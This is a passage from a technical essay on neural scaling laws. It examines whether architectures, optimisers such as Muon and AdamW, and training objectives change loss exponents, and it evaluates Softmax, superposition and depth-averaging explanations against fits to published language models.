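Wang proposes testing two learners on two tasks, chosen so that each learner should complete the ranking faster on one of them. The order of their exponents should then reverse between the tasks. The artificial grammar can serve as one of the two tasks. For the other, Cagnetta's group suggest that attention might do better in languages where the tree varies in shape or where a symbol's meaning depends on its surroundings. If the transformer had the steeper exponent on such a language, neither architecture would be better in general.

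A defender of the bottleneck account could still say that each architecture has a bottleneck on one of the tasks. But if every mismatch counts as a bottleneck, the two positions differ only on whether well-matched learners eventually reach the same maximum exponent.

### If the unconstrained network has a bottleneck

If the bottleneck account is right for the molecules, removing a fault from the unconstrained network should raise its data exponent towards eSEN's 0.75, even without building rotational symmetry into it. Random rotations, the extra penalty and averaging didn't have that effect.

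Depth might also explain some of the differences in exponent. Before fitting any exponents, Ngo and Ravanbakhsh found that, at about one million parameters, the unconstrained network got worse as they added layers. They attribute this to known problems in which the atoms' representations become too similar or too much information has to pass through a few connections. They therefore gave it five layers, while EGNN and eSEN had 12. Fixing these problems and training a deeper unconstrained network would test whether its exponent rises. But depth can't explain all of the differences, because GemNet-OC had four layers and still scaled more steeply than EGNN.

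Better training fixes some failures. Ngo and Ravanbakhsh also tried a plain transformer that received the atoms' coordinates directly, and it soon stopped improving. But *Learning Inter-Atomic Potentials without Explicit Equivariance* (2025) used a general-purpose transformer successfully by adding a training objective that encourages its internal features to follow rotations of the atoms. This makes the bottleneck reply more plausible, though a model that works can still have a shallow exponent.

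The exponents show no sign yet of a shared maximum. The data exponents range from 0.31 to 0.75 without clustering, and eSEN's compute exponent was still rising at the highest order tested.

### If the unconstrained network catches up

A different reply is that there is only a finite amount to learn about rotation. Once a large unconstrained network has learned it, its loss should fall as steeply as an equivariant network's. On a logarithmic plot, its curve would bend downwards and then run parallel to the equivariant network's, so the compute multiplier would stop growing.

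In *Pushing the limits of unconstrained machine-learned interatomic potentials*, Bigi, Pegolo and colleagues (2026) estimate how much data a network would need to learn symmetries that aren't built in. If a potential changes noticeably over about 0.1 ångströms and the furthest important neighbour is 4 ångströms away, the network would need to see each arrangement of atoms in about 20,000 orientations, which a large dataset can roughly provide. Learning that the order of 30 neighbours doesn't matter would take 30! examples of each arrangement, or about 10^32. This is why almost every modern potential builds in this second symmetry, including the ones called unconstrained.

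Bigi and colleagues trained unconstrained networks on large datasets and matched the accuracy of the best equivariant ones, though their networks often needed more passes over the data. This doesn't show that the exponents become equal. The estimate of 20,000 also assumes a fixed resolution. If a more accurate potential has to resolve 0.05 ångströms, the number rises to 80,000, so it might keep growing as the network improves.

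The best evidence for parallel curves is in *Does equivariance matter at scale?* (Brehmer, Behrends and colleagues, 2024), which compares an ordinary transformer with an equivariant one at predicting how simulated rigid bodies move and collide. The equivariant transformer's loss was lower by a similar factor at every compute budget from 10^16 to 10^19 FLOPs. When data was limited, augmenting the data with random rotations and other symmetry transformations let the ordinary transformer close most of the gap if it trained for long enough.

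An exact symmetry therefore doesn't always change the exponent. Both of these transformers already ignored the order of their inputs and kept each object rigid, and Brehmer and colleagues chose an equivariant design that closely resembled an ordinary transformer. The molecular networks differed in more ways, so I'm less confident that rotational symmetry alone explains their exponents, but those exponents still depend on the architecture.

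Ngo and Ravanbakhsh saw no downward bend in the unconstrained network's curve up to 79 million parameters. Training both that network and eSEN over a much wider range would directly test the reply that the unconstrained network eventually catches up. If the multiplier levelled off, the difference in exponents would be temporary.

### Whether language has structure of this kind

Language has no known symmetry as exact as rotation. The nearest equivalent is that a phrase usually means much the same at the start of a document as in the middle, and transformers already apply the same weights at every position. Sentences are also hierarchical, but their trees vary in shape and the right reading of a phrase often depends on distant context, so a network designed around fixed pairs of words would fit real text badly.

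The architecture can still affect the exponent on text. In *Scaling Laws and Tradeoffs in Recurrent Networks of Expressive Neurons*, Spieler, Martius and Levina (2026) trained recurrent networks to predict characters from Wikipedia. Networks whose units combined their inputs in a simpler way improved more slowly as they grew, even after accounting for total parameter count. The comparison included only recurrent networks, so it doesn't show that any of them scales better than a transformer.

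If the exponent depends on both the task and the learner, the best language architectures could have similar exponents because they all fit language about equally well. Under the bottleneck account, their exponents are similar because they are all close to the maximum set by the text. An architecture that exploited some undiscovered regularity of language and scaled much more steeply would be evidence against the bottleneck account. The looped and grown transformers described earlier raise the exponent by only about 5%, which is too little to decide between the two explanations.

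## What the optimiser and the objective change

The bottleneck account also treats the optimiser and the objective as possible limits on learning. Researchers have compared optimisers on language models in some detail, and most of the differences they find look like changes in the power law's coefficient. In several mathematical models, though, the optimiser changes the exponent. There is much less evidence on objectives.

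### How SGD, AdamW and Muon differ

SGD moves each parameter in proportion to its gradient. AdamW divides a running average of each parameter's gradient by the gradient's typical recent size, so parameters with small gradients move about as far as those with large ones. It also shrinks all the weights slightly at every step (weight decay). Muon updates a whole weight matrix at once. It averages recent gradients into a matrix M = UΣVᵀ, where Σ lists the strengths of M's independent directions. It then uses UVᵀ as the update, which sets all those strengths to 1. If one direction has a strength of 10 and another 0.1, SGD moves 100 times as far along the first, while Muon moves equally far along both.

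Rare features tend to produce weak directions in the gradient, so Muon should learn them sooner. Two other recent optimisers, Shampoo and SOAP, also rescale whole matrices, using records of past gradients.

### Muon's compute saving

*Muon is Scalable for LLM Training* (Liu, Su and colleagues, 2025) compared Muon with AdamW on Llama-style transformers of 399 million to 1.5 billion parameters. They searched for the best AdamW settings at each size and reused them for Muon, after rescaling Muon's steps to match AdamW's. Muon needed about 52% of AdamW's compute to reach the same loss. The fitted laws for loss as a function of compute C were 2.506·C^(−0.052) for Muon and 2.608·C^(−0.054) for AdamW, so Muon's curve was lower but very slightly shallower.

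Taken literally, those exponents imply that Muon's compute multiplier shrinks by about 8% with each tenfold increase in compute. But these fits leave out the irreducible loss, and that omission can make the better method's curve look slightly shallower, as with xLSTM. *Muon* (2025) tested the same optimiser in other transformer designs and found that the optimiser needed 48–52% of AdamW's compute, and that the saving grew slightly with model size.

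*Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026) reports a similar pattern for the DANA optimisers, which change how momentum is scheduled. In fits that allow for a constant, the compute exponent was 0.211 for AdamW and about 0.217 for the DANA variants, which the paper describes as a vertical shift between the curves. This 3% difference in exponent has little effect over the range of most experiments, but over a millionfold increase in compute it would raise the compute multiplier by nearly half. It is also not much smaller than the 5% difference that Chen and colleagues count as a real effect of architecture.

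### When wrong settings look like a different exponent

Other groups found that Muon's advantage faded with scale. *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales* (Qiu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports that Wen and colleagues measured a multiplier of at most 1.4, which fell to 1.1 for models of 1.2 billion parameters. Qiu's group suspected that the larger models had the wrong settings.

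Qiu's group tuned each optimiser thoroughly at 190 million parameters, then used rules to set the learning rate and weight decay for larger models. The learning rates followed muP, which keeps the change in each layer's output similar at every width, and weight decay fell in inverse proportion to width. With these rules, Muon, SOAP and Shampoo all kept a multiplier of about 1.4 in models of up to 1.4 billion parameters. When the group instead scaled both Muon's learning rate and its weight decay as 1/width, which works well for AdamW, Muon's multiplier at the largest size fell below 1.1.

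If data grew in proportion to model size, compute rose about 54-fold over that range, and the multiplier's fall from 1.4 to 1.1 implies that Muon's exponent is about 6% lower than AdamW's. So a mistake in scaling two settings can create a difference as large as the ones in the best architecture experiments. The measurement is sensitive to small errors because the curves are shallow. With a raw slope of 0.05, a 2% error in the loss changes the estimated compute by about 40%.

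The best settings also change with model size by different amounts for different optimisers. In a search over three model sizes, *Factored One-sided Adam-Moment for Practical and Scalable SOAP* (2026) found that the best learning rate for both AdamW and Muon fell by a factor of about 2.2 between 124 million and 760 million parameters. The best weight decay fell by a factor of 1.8 for AdamW but 3.2 for Muon. Reusing the small model's settings would therefore handicap Muon more than AdamW.

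Missing weight decay can look like a scaling problem. Liu's group found that the original Muon optimiser, which had no weight decay, lost its advantage as models and training runs grew, because some weights became too large. Adding weight decay fixed this. The group noticed the growing weights directly, without fitting an exponent, so this is a fairly good example of the kind of bottleneck Beren describes.

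### One set of exponents for five optimisers

Volkova, Safaryan and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Robust Scaling Laws for Optimizers*, trained two families of transformers with five optimisers, in more than 250 runs. The models had 50 million to 1.5 billion parameters and saw 30 to 200 tokens per parameter. Volkova's group first fitted a separate Chinchilla law to each optimiser. They then tried a law in which every optimiser shares AdamW's constants but has its own multipliers for parameters and data:

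L = E + A/(ρ_N·N)^α + B/(ρ_D·D)^β

A data multiplier ρ_D of 2 means that the optimiser does as well with D tokens as AdamW does with 2D.

| Optimiser | Separate fit: parameter exponent | Separate fit: data exponent | Separate fit: E | Data multiplier, OLMo models | Data multiplier, Llama models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdamW | 0.49 | 0.38 | 2.11 | 1 | 1 |
| Muon | 0.40 | 0.27 | 1.90 | 2.08 | 1.41 |
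| Scion | 0.34 | 0.24 | 1.80 | 1.99 | 1.73 |
| Shampoo | 0.46 | 0.27 | 2.00 | 1.55 | 1.16 |
| SOAP | 0.44 | 0.26 | 2.00 | 2.57 | 1.75 |

In the separate fits, AdamW has the steepest curve and the highest irreducible loss. The fits are too unstable to support this comparison because of the usual trade-off between the constants. AdamW's coefficient A, for example, was 4,966 with an error of 4,612.

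The shared law is more stable. When Volkova's group fitted both versions to models below 1 billion parameters and predicted the loss at 1.5 billion, the shared law had less than half the error of the other. The parameter multipliers were between 0.95 and 1.02, so the optimisers differed almost entirely in the data term, which also includes the extra loss from taking too few steps.

However, the exponents in this shared law are equal by assumption, so its success at forecasting doesn't establish that they are equal. On the runs used for fitting, its error for Muon was 6 to 27 times that of the separate fit, depending on the model family. Volkova's group also retuned only the learning rate at each size and kept the smallest model's other settings. Given the results of Qiu's group on weight decay, keeping those settings could hide a real difference in exponent or create a false one.

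### Models in which the optimiser changes the exponent

*Muon in Associative Memory Learning* (2026) analyses a network that memorises associations whose frequencies fall with rank k as k^(−(1+a)). After T steps, Muon's loss falls roughly as T^(−2), while that of plain gradient descent falls no faster than about T^(−a/(1+a)). With a = 0.5, cutting the loss 100-fold takes 10 times as many steps with Muon and at least a million times as many with gradient descent. This is because gradient descent learns common associations much faster than rare ones, while Muon learns all of them at a similar rate.

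Experiments with language models have found no effect this dramatic. This may be partly because they compare Muon with AdamW, which already evens out progress to some extent. But *Muon in Associative Memory Learning* finds that an optimiser working on individual parameters can match Muon only if it is given the task's hidden structure in advance, so the choice of AdamW as the baseline can't fully explain the difference.

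No optimiser can learn an independent fact that hasn't appeared in the training text, so none can beat the data exponent of Hutter's memoriser, a/(1+a), on such facts.

In the theory from Volkova's group, the exponent also depends on the optimiser. For a simple quadratic loss with a power-law spectrum, the loss falls as a power of the number of steps, with exponent ω for gradient descent and ω + 1 for an accelerated version that uses momentum. To reconcile this with their shared exponents, Volkova and colleagues assume that the theoretical loss must be raised to some power to match the real one, and they choose that power to give every optimiser the same exponent. The theory gives no independent support for the shared law, because it is by assumption that the optimisers differ in coefficient rather than exponent.

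### Preconditioning up to a ceiling

Preconditioning rescales the gradient so that the learner makes faster progress in weak directions. AdamW, Muon, SOAP and Shampoo all do this in some form. *Coupled Scaling* reports that Ramani and Jain (2026) found that preconditioning changed the fitted parameter exponent in random-feature regression, where a linear model learns from fixed random features.

The earlier spectral model shows one way this could happen. Suppose the variances fall as k^(−1.5), the number of training steps grows in proportion to the number of features N, and gradient noise is negligible. Plain gradient descent then learns about N^(2/3) directions, fewer than the model can hold, so the loss falls as N^(−1/3). Now suppose a preconditioner makes the learning speed proportional to the square root of the variance. Training would then be long enough to learn about N^(4/3) directions,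 but the model can hold only about N, so the loss falls as N^(−1/2).

A stronger preconditioner wouldn't raise the exponent, because capacity has become the limit. The bottleneck account predicts this kind of ceiling, and AdamW and Muon could have similar exponents because both have reached it. Liu and Gore would also expect similar exponents, since they attribute the exponent in training time to the network's Softmax function and hold that the optimiser can change only the coefficient.

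The optimiser can also change what a network learns without changing its loss much. *Coupled Scaling* reports that Jha and Reagen (2026) compared GPT-style models trained with AdamW and with another optimiser, Dion. The models' representations differed in effective rank, which measures how many directions they use. The difference remained when extra training brought the models to roughly the same loss. Liu and colleagues found that in over 90% of a large model's weight matrices, Muon spread the strength over more directions than AdamW did. If trained models reflect the dataset, models with the same loss can still reflect it rather differently.

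### How feature learning can raise an exponent

Preconditioning speeds up learning with a given set of features. A network can also improve its features, if its learning rates and initial weights allow it. *How Feature Learning Can Improve Neural Scaling Laws*, by Bordelon, Atanasov and Pehlevan, reports that feature learning makes the scaling curves for hard targets steeper in both training time and compute.

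A task is "hard" here if, with the initial features held fixed, the reducible loss after time t falls as t^(−β) with β below 1. The total squared weight needed to fit the target then keeps growing as t^(1−β) as the network learns more directions. If β is above 1, the network can represent the whole target with finite total squared weight.

A rough calculation for a linear network with one hidden layer shows why that growth helps. The gradient for each layer is proportional to the weights in the other, so the network learns faster as its overall weight grows. Let τ be the time that a network with fixed features would need to make the same progress. The overall weight is then about τ^((1−β)/2), the square root of the total squared weight, and

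dτ/dt ∝ τ^((1−β)/2)

The solution is τ ∝ t^(2/(1+β)). Substituting this into τ^(−β) gives a loss that falls as

- t^(−β) for an easy target, with β above 1
- t^(−2β/(1+β)) for a hard target, with β below 1

For β = 0.5 the exponent rises from 0.5 to 0.67, and for β = 0.2 it rises from 0.2 to 0.33. As β approaches zero, the new exponent approaches twice the original.

The improved exponent in this calculation still depends on β, which depends on the architecture's initial kernel as well as on the data. Two architectures with β of 0.2 and 0.5 on the same data would have different exponents even after both had learned features, though the ratio between them would fall from 2.5 to 2. A defender of the bottleneck account can count fixed features as a bottleneck that feature learning removes, but that would not explain the remaining difference.

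Feature learning also makes it more important how training settings scale with width. If learning rates shrink too fast as width grows, the largest networks may hardly change their features, and the loss curve could become shallower because these networks actually learn differently from smaller ones.

### When the objective uses only ten features

An objective can hide structure in the data. Suppose a dataset contains infinitely many features, and missing the kth one adds k^(−1.5) to the loss under an objective that counts all of them. A second objective applies the same penalties to the first ten features and leaves out the rest, roughly as part-of-speech tagging leaves out most of what a text contains. Models trained on either objective learn the features in order.

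| Features learned | Reducible loss, all features count | Reducible loss, only ten count |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.61 | 1.00 |
| 5 | 0.85 | 0.23 |
| 10 | 0.62 | 0 |
| 100 | 0.20 | 0 |
| 1,000 | 0.06 | 0 |

The first loss approaches a power law with an exponent of 0.5. The second reaches its minimum after ten features, and increasing model size doesn't reduce it further. The data, architecture and optimiser are the same in both cases, so whether there is a scaling law depends only on the objective.

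An objective can also change the exponent while keeping the power law. If a third objective uses every feature but the loss from missing the kth feature falls as k^(−2), its total loss falls with an exponent of 1 instead of 0.5. The account allows this, but it is testable only if researchers can identify the part of the data that the objective rewards without using the loss curve. For example, shuffling the paragraphs of each document should barely affect the loss curve of a part-of-speech tagger but should change that of a next-token predictor, which can use connections between paragraphs.

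### Left-to-right and masked prediction

Comparing two objectives that both use the whole text would be a stricter test. An autoregressive language model predicts each token from the ones before it. A masked model predicts hidden tokens from the visible ones on both sides. A masked diffusion model is trained to do this with anywhere from a few to all of the tokens hidden, so it can generate a whole text by filling in tokens gradually.

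The probability of a text doesn't depend on the order in which its tokens are revealed. For two tokens, p(x₁)·p(x₂|x₁) equals p(x₂)·p(x₁|x₂). A perfect left-to-right predictor would therefore have the same total loss on a text as a perfect any-order predictor, equal to the text's entropy. Masked diffusion can use a weighted average of the loss over masking levels that bounds this total from above, which allows a comparison with autoregressive training. A model that always hides 15% of the tokens has an easier task, so its average loss isn't comparable.

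The two objectives still require different amounts of learning. In a passage of ten tokens, a left-to-right model makes ten kinds of prediction, one for each position. A masked model has to predict each position from any subset of the other nine tokens, which gives 10 × 2^9 = 5,120 kinds. Many of these share the same regularities, so the extra learning could be much less than the 512-fold difference suggests. Training a masked model is also noisier, because its predictions range from often easy when almost no tokens are hidden to nearly hopeless when almost all are.

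If the masked model's extra work multiplies the required compute by the same factor at every scale, the objective changes only the coefficient. If that factor grows with the number of features learned, the masked model has a smaller exponent. The bottleneck account doesn't clearly predict which will happen, because both objectives reward learning the full distribution of the text. Equal exponents would fit the account well, but they would also fit Liu and Gore's view if both models use Softmax to predict tokens.

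The earlier experiments that merged image classes or penalised a molecular network for errors on rotated copies don't settle the question, because neither compared two objectives that reward learning the whole input.

A test on language would need to tune the training recipe separately for each objective and control how often the models see the same text. When a passage is repeated with different tokens hidden, a masked model gets a new prediction problem, while an autoregressive model gets the same one each time. The masked model might therefore overfit more slowly when text is scarce, and its scaling exponent could differ between repeated and fresh text.

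## Power laws that arise without power laws in the data

Most data-based explanations of scaling start from features or directions whose sizes already fall as a power law. It would count against the form claim if a network's loss followed a power law on data that contain no power law. Barkeshli and colleagues report that this happens when transformers learn random walks on graphs. Yizhou Liu, Jeff Gore and their coauthors go further and derive fixed exponents for a wide range of data from the way networks compute.

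### Random walks on graphs

A graph is a set of nodes with edges connecting some pairs. Barkeshli's group make training sequences by starting at one node and repeatedly stepping to a random neighbour, recording each node as a token. The transformer has to predict the next node. Only the current node is useful for this prediction, so there is no grammar or long context to learn.

The main graph has 8,192 nodes and 53,292 edges, placed at random so that every pair of nodes is equally likely to be connected. A typical node has about 13 neighbours, and the walk is equally likely to move to any of them. No node is visited much more often than the rest, and correlations along the walk decay exponentially, so neither the frequencies nor the correlations follow a power law.

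The group trained two-layer transformers on such walks, using each sequence once and trying 14 learning rates. They fitted a power law plus a constant to the losses, and an exponential curve for comparison. The last two columns of the table show how many times larger the exponential curve's squared error was.

| Source of the walks | Power law in the data | Parameter exponent | Data exponent | Error ratio, parameters | Error ratio, data |
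|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random graph, 1,000 nodes | No | 0.67 | 0.68 | 8 | 58 |
| Random graph, 8,192 nodes | No | 1.03 | 0.75 | 7 | 24 |
| Same size, unequal step probabilities | No | 0.93 | 0.74 | 6 | 41 |
| Graph with a few highly connected nodes, 8,192 nodes | Yes | 0.82 | 0.74 | 5 | 38 |
| Random graph, 50,000 nodes | No | 2.44 | 1.36 | 3 | 8 |

The three graphs with 8,192 nodes have almost the same data exponent, although only one of them has a power law in its connections. Graph size made a larger difference, since the data exponent on the largest graph is twice that on the smallest. These experiments are evidence that the loss can follow a power law without one in the data, though the data can still strongly affect the exponent.

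The fits are less decisive than they first appear. Barkeshli and colleagues describe their power-law fits for data scaling as 50 to 100 times better than exponential fits, but the errors they list give smaller ratios for most of the graphs. Beating a single exponential is also weak evidence for a power law, because many gently bending curves would beat it too. They report that the fitted constants depend on which runs they include, and that the graph results needed a more careful search over training settings than the language results did. The graphs are also finite, so a large enough model could learn one completely, and the power law would then end.

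### What a table of counts would achieve

A simple program could learn the walk by counting how often each step occurs. Its average loss above the entropy would be about (2E − n)/(2D), where E here is the number of edges, n is the number of nodes and D is the number of tokens. For the main graph this is about 49,000/D, or 0.005 after ten million tokens. Counting therefore has a data exponent of 1, as in the variance-limited regime of Bahri's group. So a power law in the amount of data doesn't require a ranking of features.

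The transformers improved more slowly than counting would on the main graph, with an exponent of 0.75, but faster on the largest graph, with an exponent of 1.36. Perhaps they had learned that all neighbours are equally likely, in which case they only needed to learn which nodes were neighbours. Hutter's memoriser learns equally common items exponentially fast, so a learner that used this shortcut could improve faster than counting would.

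The law for parameters is harder to explain from the data. The main graph amounts to a list of about 107,000 possible steps, all about equally common. In the ranked-feature model, if a network used the same number of parameters to store each step, its loss would fall linearly as parameters were added, reaching zero once it had stored the whole list. The transformers' losses looked like a power law instead.

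Barkeshli's group suggest that a power law might develop in the network's internal activations even though the data have none. If so, the spectral theories could correctly describe how the loss follows from a spectrum but be wrong about where the spectrum comes from. Comparing the activations of trained and untrained networks on the same walks would test this directly.

They also suggest that the parameter law might disappear if researchers could find the best possible optimiser and settings for each model size. They argue that in many cases a small model can represent a good solution but training fails to find it. Larger models reach a given loss in fewer steps, which may mean that good solutions are easier to find with more parameters.

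This suggestion is hard to reconcile with the bottleneck account, in which Beren expects the power law to appear once the optimiser stops limiting the model. If Barkeshli and colleagues are right, the parameter law on these graphs results from limited optimisation, and removing the bottleneck would remove the law.

### From word pairs to natural text

The same group trained two-layer transformers on their progressively simpler versions of natural text. In the simplest version, each token depends only on the one before it, with probabilities computed from token-pair counts in FineWeb-Edu.

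| Training text | Estimated entropy (nats per token) | Parameter exponent | Data exponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word pairs | 5.40 | 0.98 | 0.55 |
| Written by a one-layer transformer | 4.04 | 0.55 | 0.47 |
| Written by a two-layer transformer | 3.81 | 0.50 | 0.46 |
| FineWeb-Edu | 3.18 | 0.50 | 0.41 |

The parameter exponent halves as the text becomes more complex while the learner stays the same, which is direct evidence that data can influence an exponent. The data exponent changes less, and Barkeshli and colleagues describe it as relatively stable. Its decline from 0.55 to 0.41 is suggestive at best, because its values vary by 0.05 to 0.09 between models of different sizes.

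Word frequencies in the text made from word pairs do roughly follow a power law, and this text gave the cleanest power-law fits, with exponential curves fitting 56 and 392 times worse. A ranked structure in the data may therefore sharpen a power law that would have existed anyway.

### Why Softmax could slow training to a one-third power

A language model gives every possible next token a score, called a logit. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the total. A confident prediction requires a large gap between the highest logit and the rest. In *Universal One-third Time Scaling in Learning Peaked Distributions*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) argue that the slow growth of these gaps produces a power law.

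Suppose a model already ranks the tokens correctly and only has to become more confident. Let β be the standard deviation of its logits, and let Δ be the gap between the top two logits, measured in units of β. The runner-up's probability is then e^(−βΔ) times the winner's. Where βΔ is large, the model is already nearly certain and there is almost no loss left to remove. The remaining loss comes from contexts where Δ is smaller than about 1/β. If near-ties are about as common as slightly larger gaps, the share of such contexts is proportional to 1/β, and so is the loss:

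L ∝ 1/β

The gradient is the slope of this curve, which is proportional to 1/β². Training increases β at that rate, so

dβ/dτ ∝ 1/β²

and therefore β ∝ τ^(1/3) and L ∝ τ^(−1/3). Here τ is the sum of the learning rates over all the steps so far. With a constant learning rate it is proportional to the number of steps, and with fresh text at every step it is proportional to the amount of data. Halving the loss means doubling β, which takes eight times as much training.

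The law holds only while β is large but still far below the value needed to match the target. If the target probabilities are fairly even, β never has to grow much and the loss falls exponentially.

Liu and colleagues tested this with a one-layer network that learned to copy another network's probabilities over 128 outputs. The loss approached the one-third law when the target was confident. Giving the inputs or the target network a power-law spectrum changed the coefficient but not the exponent. When they removed Softmax and trained the network to match the logits directly, the loss fell exponentially unless the inputs had a power-law spectrum. With such inputs, the loss followed a power law with exponent a/(1+a), as in the spectral model of gradient descent. The data's spectrum therefore determined the exponent in the linear network but not in the network with Softmax.

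The mechanism still requires data in which the correct predictions are mostly confident and there is a steady supply of near-ties. If near-ties are scarcer, with a density proportional to Δ^q for small Δ, the same steps give an exponent of (1+q)/(3+q), which is 1/3 for q = 0 and 1/2 for q = 1. The exponent 1/3 is therefore universal only across data in which the density of gaps is finite and above zero at Δ = 0. This condition is mild, and researchers can check it without fitting a scaling law.

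Random walks in which every step is equally likely don't meet this condition, because all the neighbours of a node are exactly tied in probability. A typical node has between 10 and 80 neighbours, depending on the graph. The data exponents of 0.68 to 1.36 from those walks therefore neither confirm nor refute the one-third law.

### From the output layer to attention

Liu's group first thought the slow Softmax was the one that produces the next-token probabilities. In the Pythia models, the standard deviation of the output logits grew at roughly the predicted rate, then stopped growing while the loss kept falling as before. The group attributed the later improvement to changes in the direction of the weights. They had seen the same pattern in a toy model with weight decay but had no derivation for it.

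Transformers also use Softmax inside attention, to set the weight of each earlier token. Liu, Kangaslahti and Gore (2026), in *Emergent One-Third Scaling Law as Attention Tries to Concentrate*, argue that this use of Softmax is the more likely source. They show that almost any smooth measure of error falls as 1/β when a confident Softmax is in the middle of a network, so the derivation doesn't depend on the usual loss function. In Pythia-12B, the logits of some attention heads kept growing with an exponent close to 1/3 late in training, but the output logits did not. The density of near-ties in the heads they examined was also above zero, as the derivation requires.

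They then trained a 160-million-parameter Pythia model to match the output logits of another model using squared error, which bypasses the output Softmax. If that Softmax had been the only cause, the loss should have converged much faster. The loss still had a power-law tail with an exponent near 1/3, and the logits of some attention heads were still growing.

This experiment could have refuted the Softmax explanation but didn't. It shows that the output layer isn't the sole cause, but not that attention is. A stronger test would change how concentrated attention has to become and check whether the loss curve changes too. Recurrent models offer another comparison, since many have no Softmax in the layers that combine tokens. If attention were the only thing slowing transformers down, these models should scale more steeply late in training, yet xLSTM's curve was about as steep as a transformer's.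 Liu's group could answer that the output Softmax slows models that lack attention.

### Width and overlapping features

The width of a transformer is the number of values it uses to represent each token, typically a few thousand. A language has many more words and concepts than that. In a space with m dimensions, only m directions can be at right angles to one another, so if a network represents more than m features, some of their directions must overlap. Researchers call this superposition.

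*Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (Liu, Liu and Gore, 2025) studies scaling in a small network that compresses a long list of features into m numbers and is trained to reconstruct the list. Each feature has its own frequency. Changing the weight decay controls how many features the network represents.

With strong weight decay, the network represents only roughly the m most common features. The loss is then the total frequency of the missing features, as in the ranked-feature model. If frequencies fall as k^(−(1+a)), the loss falls as m^(−a). The loss doesn't follow a power law if the frequencies don't.

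With negative weight decay, which pushes small weights up towards a standard size, the network represents nearly every feature, and the loss comes from their overlaps. The squared overlaps between a unit vector and m perpendicular directions add up to 1, so a random direction has an average squared overlap of 1/m with that vector. The loss therefore falls as 1/m. Liu, Liu and Gore found this law whether feature frequencies fell as a power law, exponentially or linearly. But when frequencies fell very steeply with rank, the exponent rose to about 2a, so it depended on the data again.

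With the same data, a training setting determines whether this toy model's exponent depends on the data or is fixed. The version with overlapping features has the fixed exponent and the lower loss. A defender of the bottleneck account would have to call the other version bottlenecked, but removing that bottleneck makes the exponent independent of the data's structure instead of revealing that structure.

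*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) reports a width exponent of 0.91 ± 0.04 from the group's fit to published language models. It notes that this value agrees with one interpretation of the output layer but doesn't show what causes scaling in the rest of the network.

### Depth and averaging

*Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar* (2026), from the same group, proposes that many layers of a transformer do nearly the same job and that their errors partly cancel. If ℓ layers make independent errors of the same size, the squared error of their average output is proportional to 1/ℓ.

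In the toy model, loss falls as ℓ^(−3) rather than 1/ℓ when the layers are successive steps along a smooth path from input to output. The paper favours the averaging explanation partly because other researchers have found that deleting or reordering layers often does little harm to a language model. On this view, an architecture that made each layer do distinct work could depart from the 1/ℓ law.

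### Deriving one third and one sixth

Liu and Gore add the three contributions together:

L = L₀ + c_τ/τ^(1/3) + c_m/m + c_ℓ/ℓ

The constants c_τ, c_m and c_ℓ depend on the data and the architecture, and L₀ is the irreducible loss. A transformer has about N = 12m²ℓ parameters, not counting embeddings. For a fixed N, ℓ = N/(12m²), so the two size penalties are c_m/m + 12c_ℓm²/N. Setting the derivative with respect to m to zero gives

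m³ = c_m N/(24c_ℓ)

The best width and depth therefore both grow as N^(1/3), so their ratio stays constant. Both size penalties then fall as N^(−1/3).

If training time is proportional to the amount of data, the data penalty falls as D^(−1/3). The formula for compute-optimal training then gives a compute exponent of (1/3 × 1/3)/(1/3 + 1/3) = 1/6. The best N and D both grow as the square root of compute, so the number of tokens per parameter stays constant, as Hoffmann's group found.

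Liu and Gore call this account neural scaling universality, and they expect the exponents to stay fixed as long as the three mechanisms still apply. They expect this to hold for mixtures of experts and looped transformers, although Chen's group found slightly steeper curves for transformers whose number of passes increases during training.

### How well the laws fit published models

They compared the formula with three families of language models. The Farseer family was trained for another study of scaling laws. The last column shows the exponents when they were free parameters in the fit.

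| Models | Points left out | Exponents when free |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia, 8 models | The first one or two checkpoints of each model | Time: 0.31 to 0.37 in four models |
| Chinchilla, 245 runs | The 10 with the least data | Width: 0.87 ± 0.06. Depth: 0.97 ± 0.20. Data: 0.34 ± 0.01 |
| Farseer, 404 runs | The 80 with the highest loss | Parameters: 0.30 ± 0.01. Data: 0.349 ± 0.009 |

The exponents for time and data are close to 1/3 in all three families, which is the best evidence for the theory. The evidence for the other exponents is weaker. The Chinchilla width exponent is about two standard errors below 1, and the Farseer parameter exponent is about three standard errors below 1/3. The uncertainty in the depth exponent is so large that 0.7 would fit nearly as well as 1.

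Liu and Gore tested width and depth on six Pythia models, leaving out the two smallest. They fitted three constants to those six points, which span only about a 30-fold range in parameter count, and they acknowledge that this result is less conclusive than the one for time. The Farseer data can't be used to separate width from depth, because its models increase both in proportion.

The choice of excluded runs also affects the results. Liu and Gore argue that the theory applies only after enough training, which is a fair reason to drop the least-trained runs. But they chose how many Chinchilla and Farseer runs to drop by finding the most precise fit with the exponents already fixed at their theoretical values, which biases the comparison towards the theory. The data exponent from the Chinchilla runs fell from 0.452 to 0.366 when Besiroglu's group dropped five runs, and it is 0.34 in Liu and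 Gore's fit with ten dropped, although that fit also uses a slightly different formula.

Liu and Gore also find that the compute-optimal loss closely follows the predicted one-sixth power, but they found the best model at each budget by fitting curves that already assume exponents of 1/3. Barkeshli and colleagues avoided that assumption by training a small neural network to interpolate between the Chinchilla runs, and got a compute exponent of 0.16, close to the predicted 1/6 (0.167). Other experiments agree less well with the prediction. Even with a constant in the fit, Gundlach's group found a compute exponent of 0.093 for standard transformers, and Chen's group found 0.111.

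The two-layer transformers from Barkeshli's group allow a rough check of the width law. In one set of runs on FineWeb-Edu, the width rose 32-fold, from 64 to 2,048, which multiplied total parameters by about 60. If the loss above its constant term had fallen in inverse proportion to width, the parameter exponent would have been about 0.84. The measured exponent averaged 0.35. This gap doesn't refute the width law, which is meant for large, well-trained models, because many of the models in these runs were small. But it shows that a transformer can follow a smooth power law in size that none of the three mechanisms explains.

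### Whether the joint exponents decide

The basic ranked-feature model pairs a parameter exponent of α with a data exponent of α/(1+α), while universality requires 1/3 for both.

| Fit | Parameter exponent | Data exponent | Data exponent that ranked features require |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinchilla, as published | 0.339 | 0.285 | 0.253 |
| Chinchilla refit, 240 runs | 0.348 | 0.366 | 0.258 |
| Chinchilla refit, 245 runs | 0.345 | 0.452 | 0.257 |
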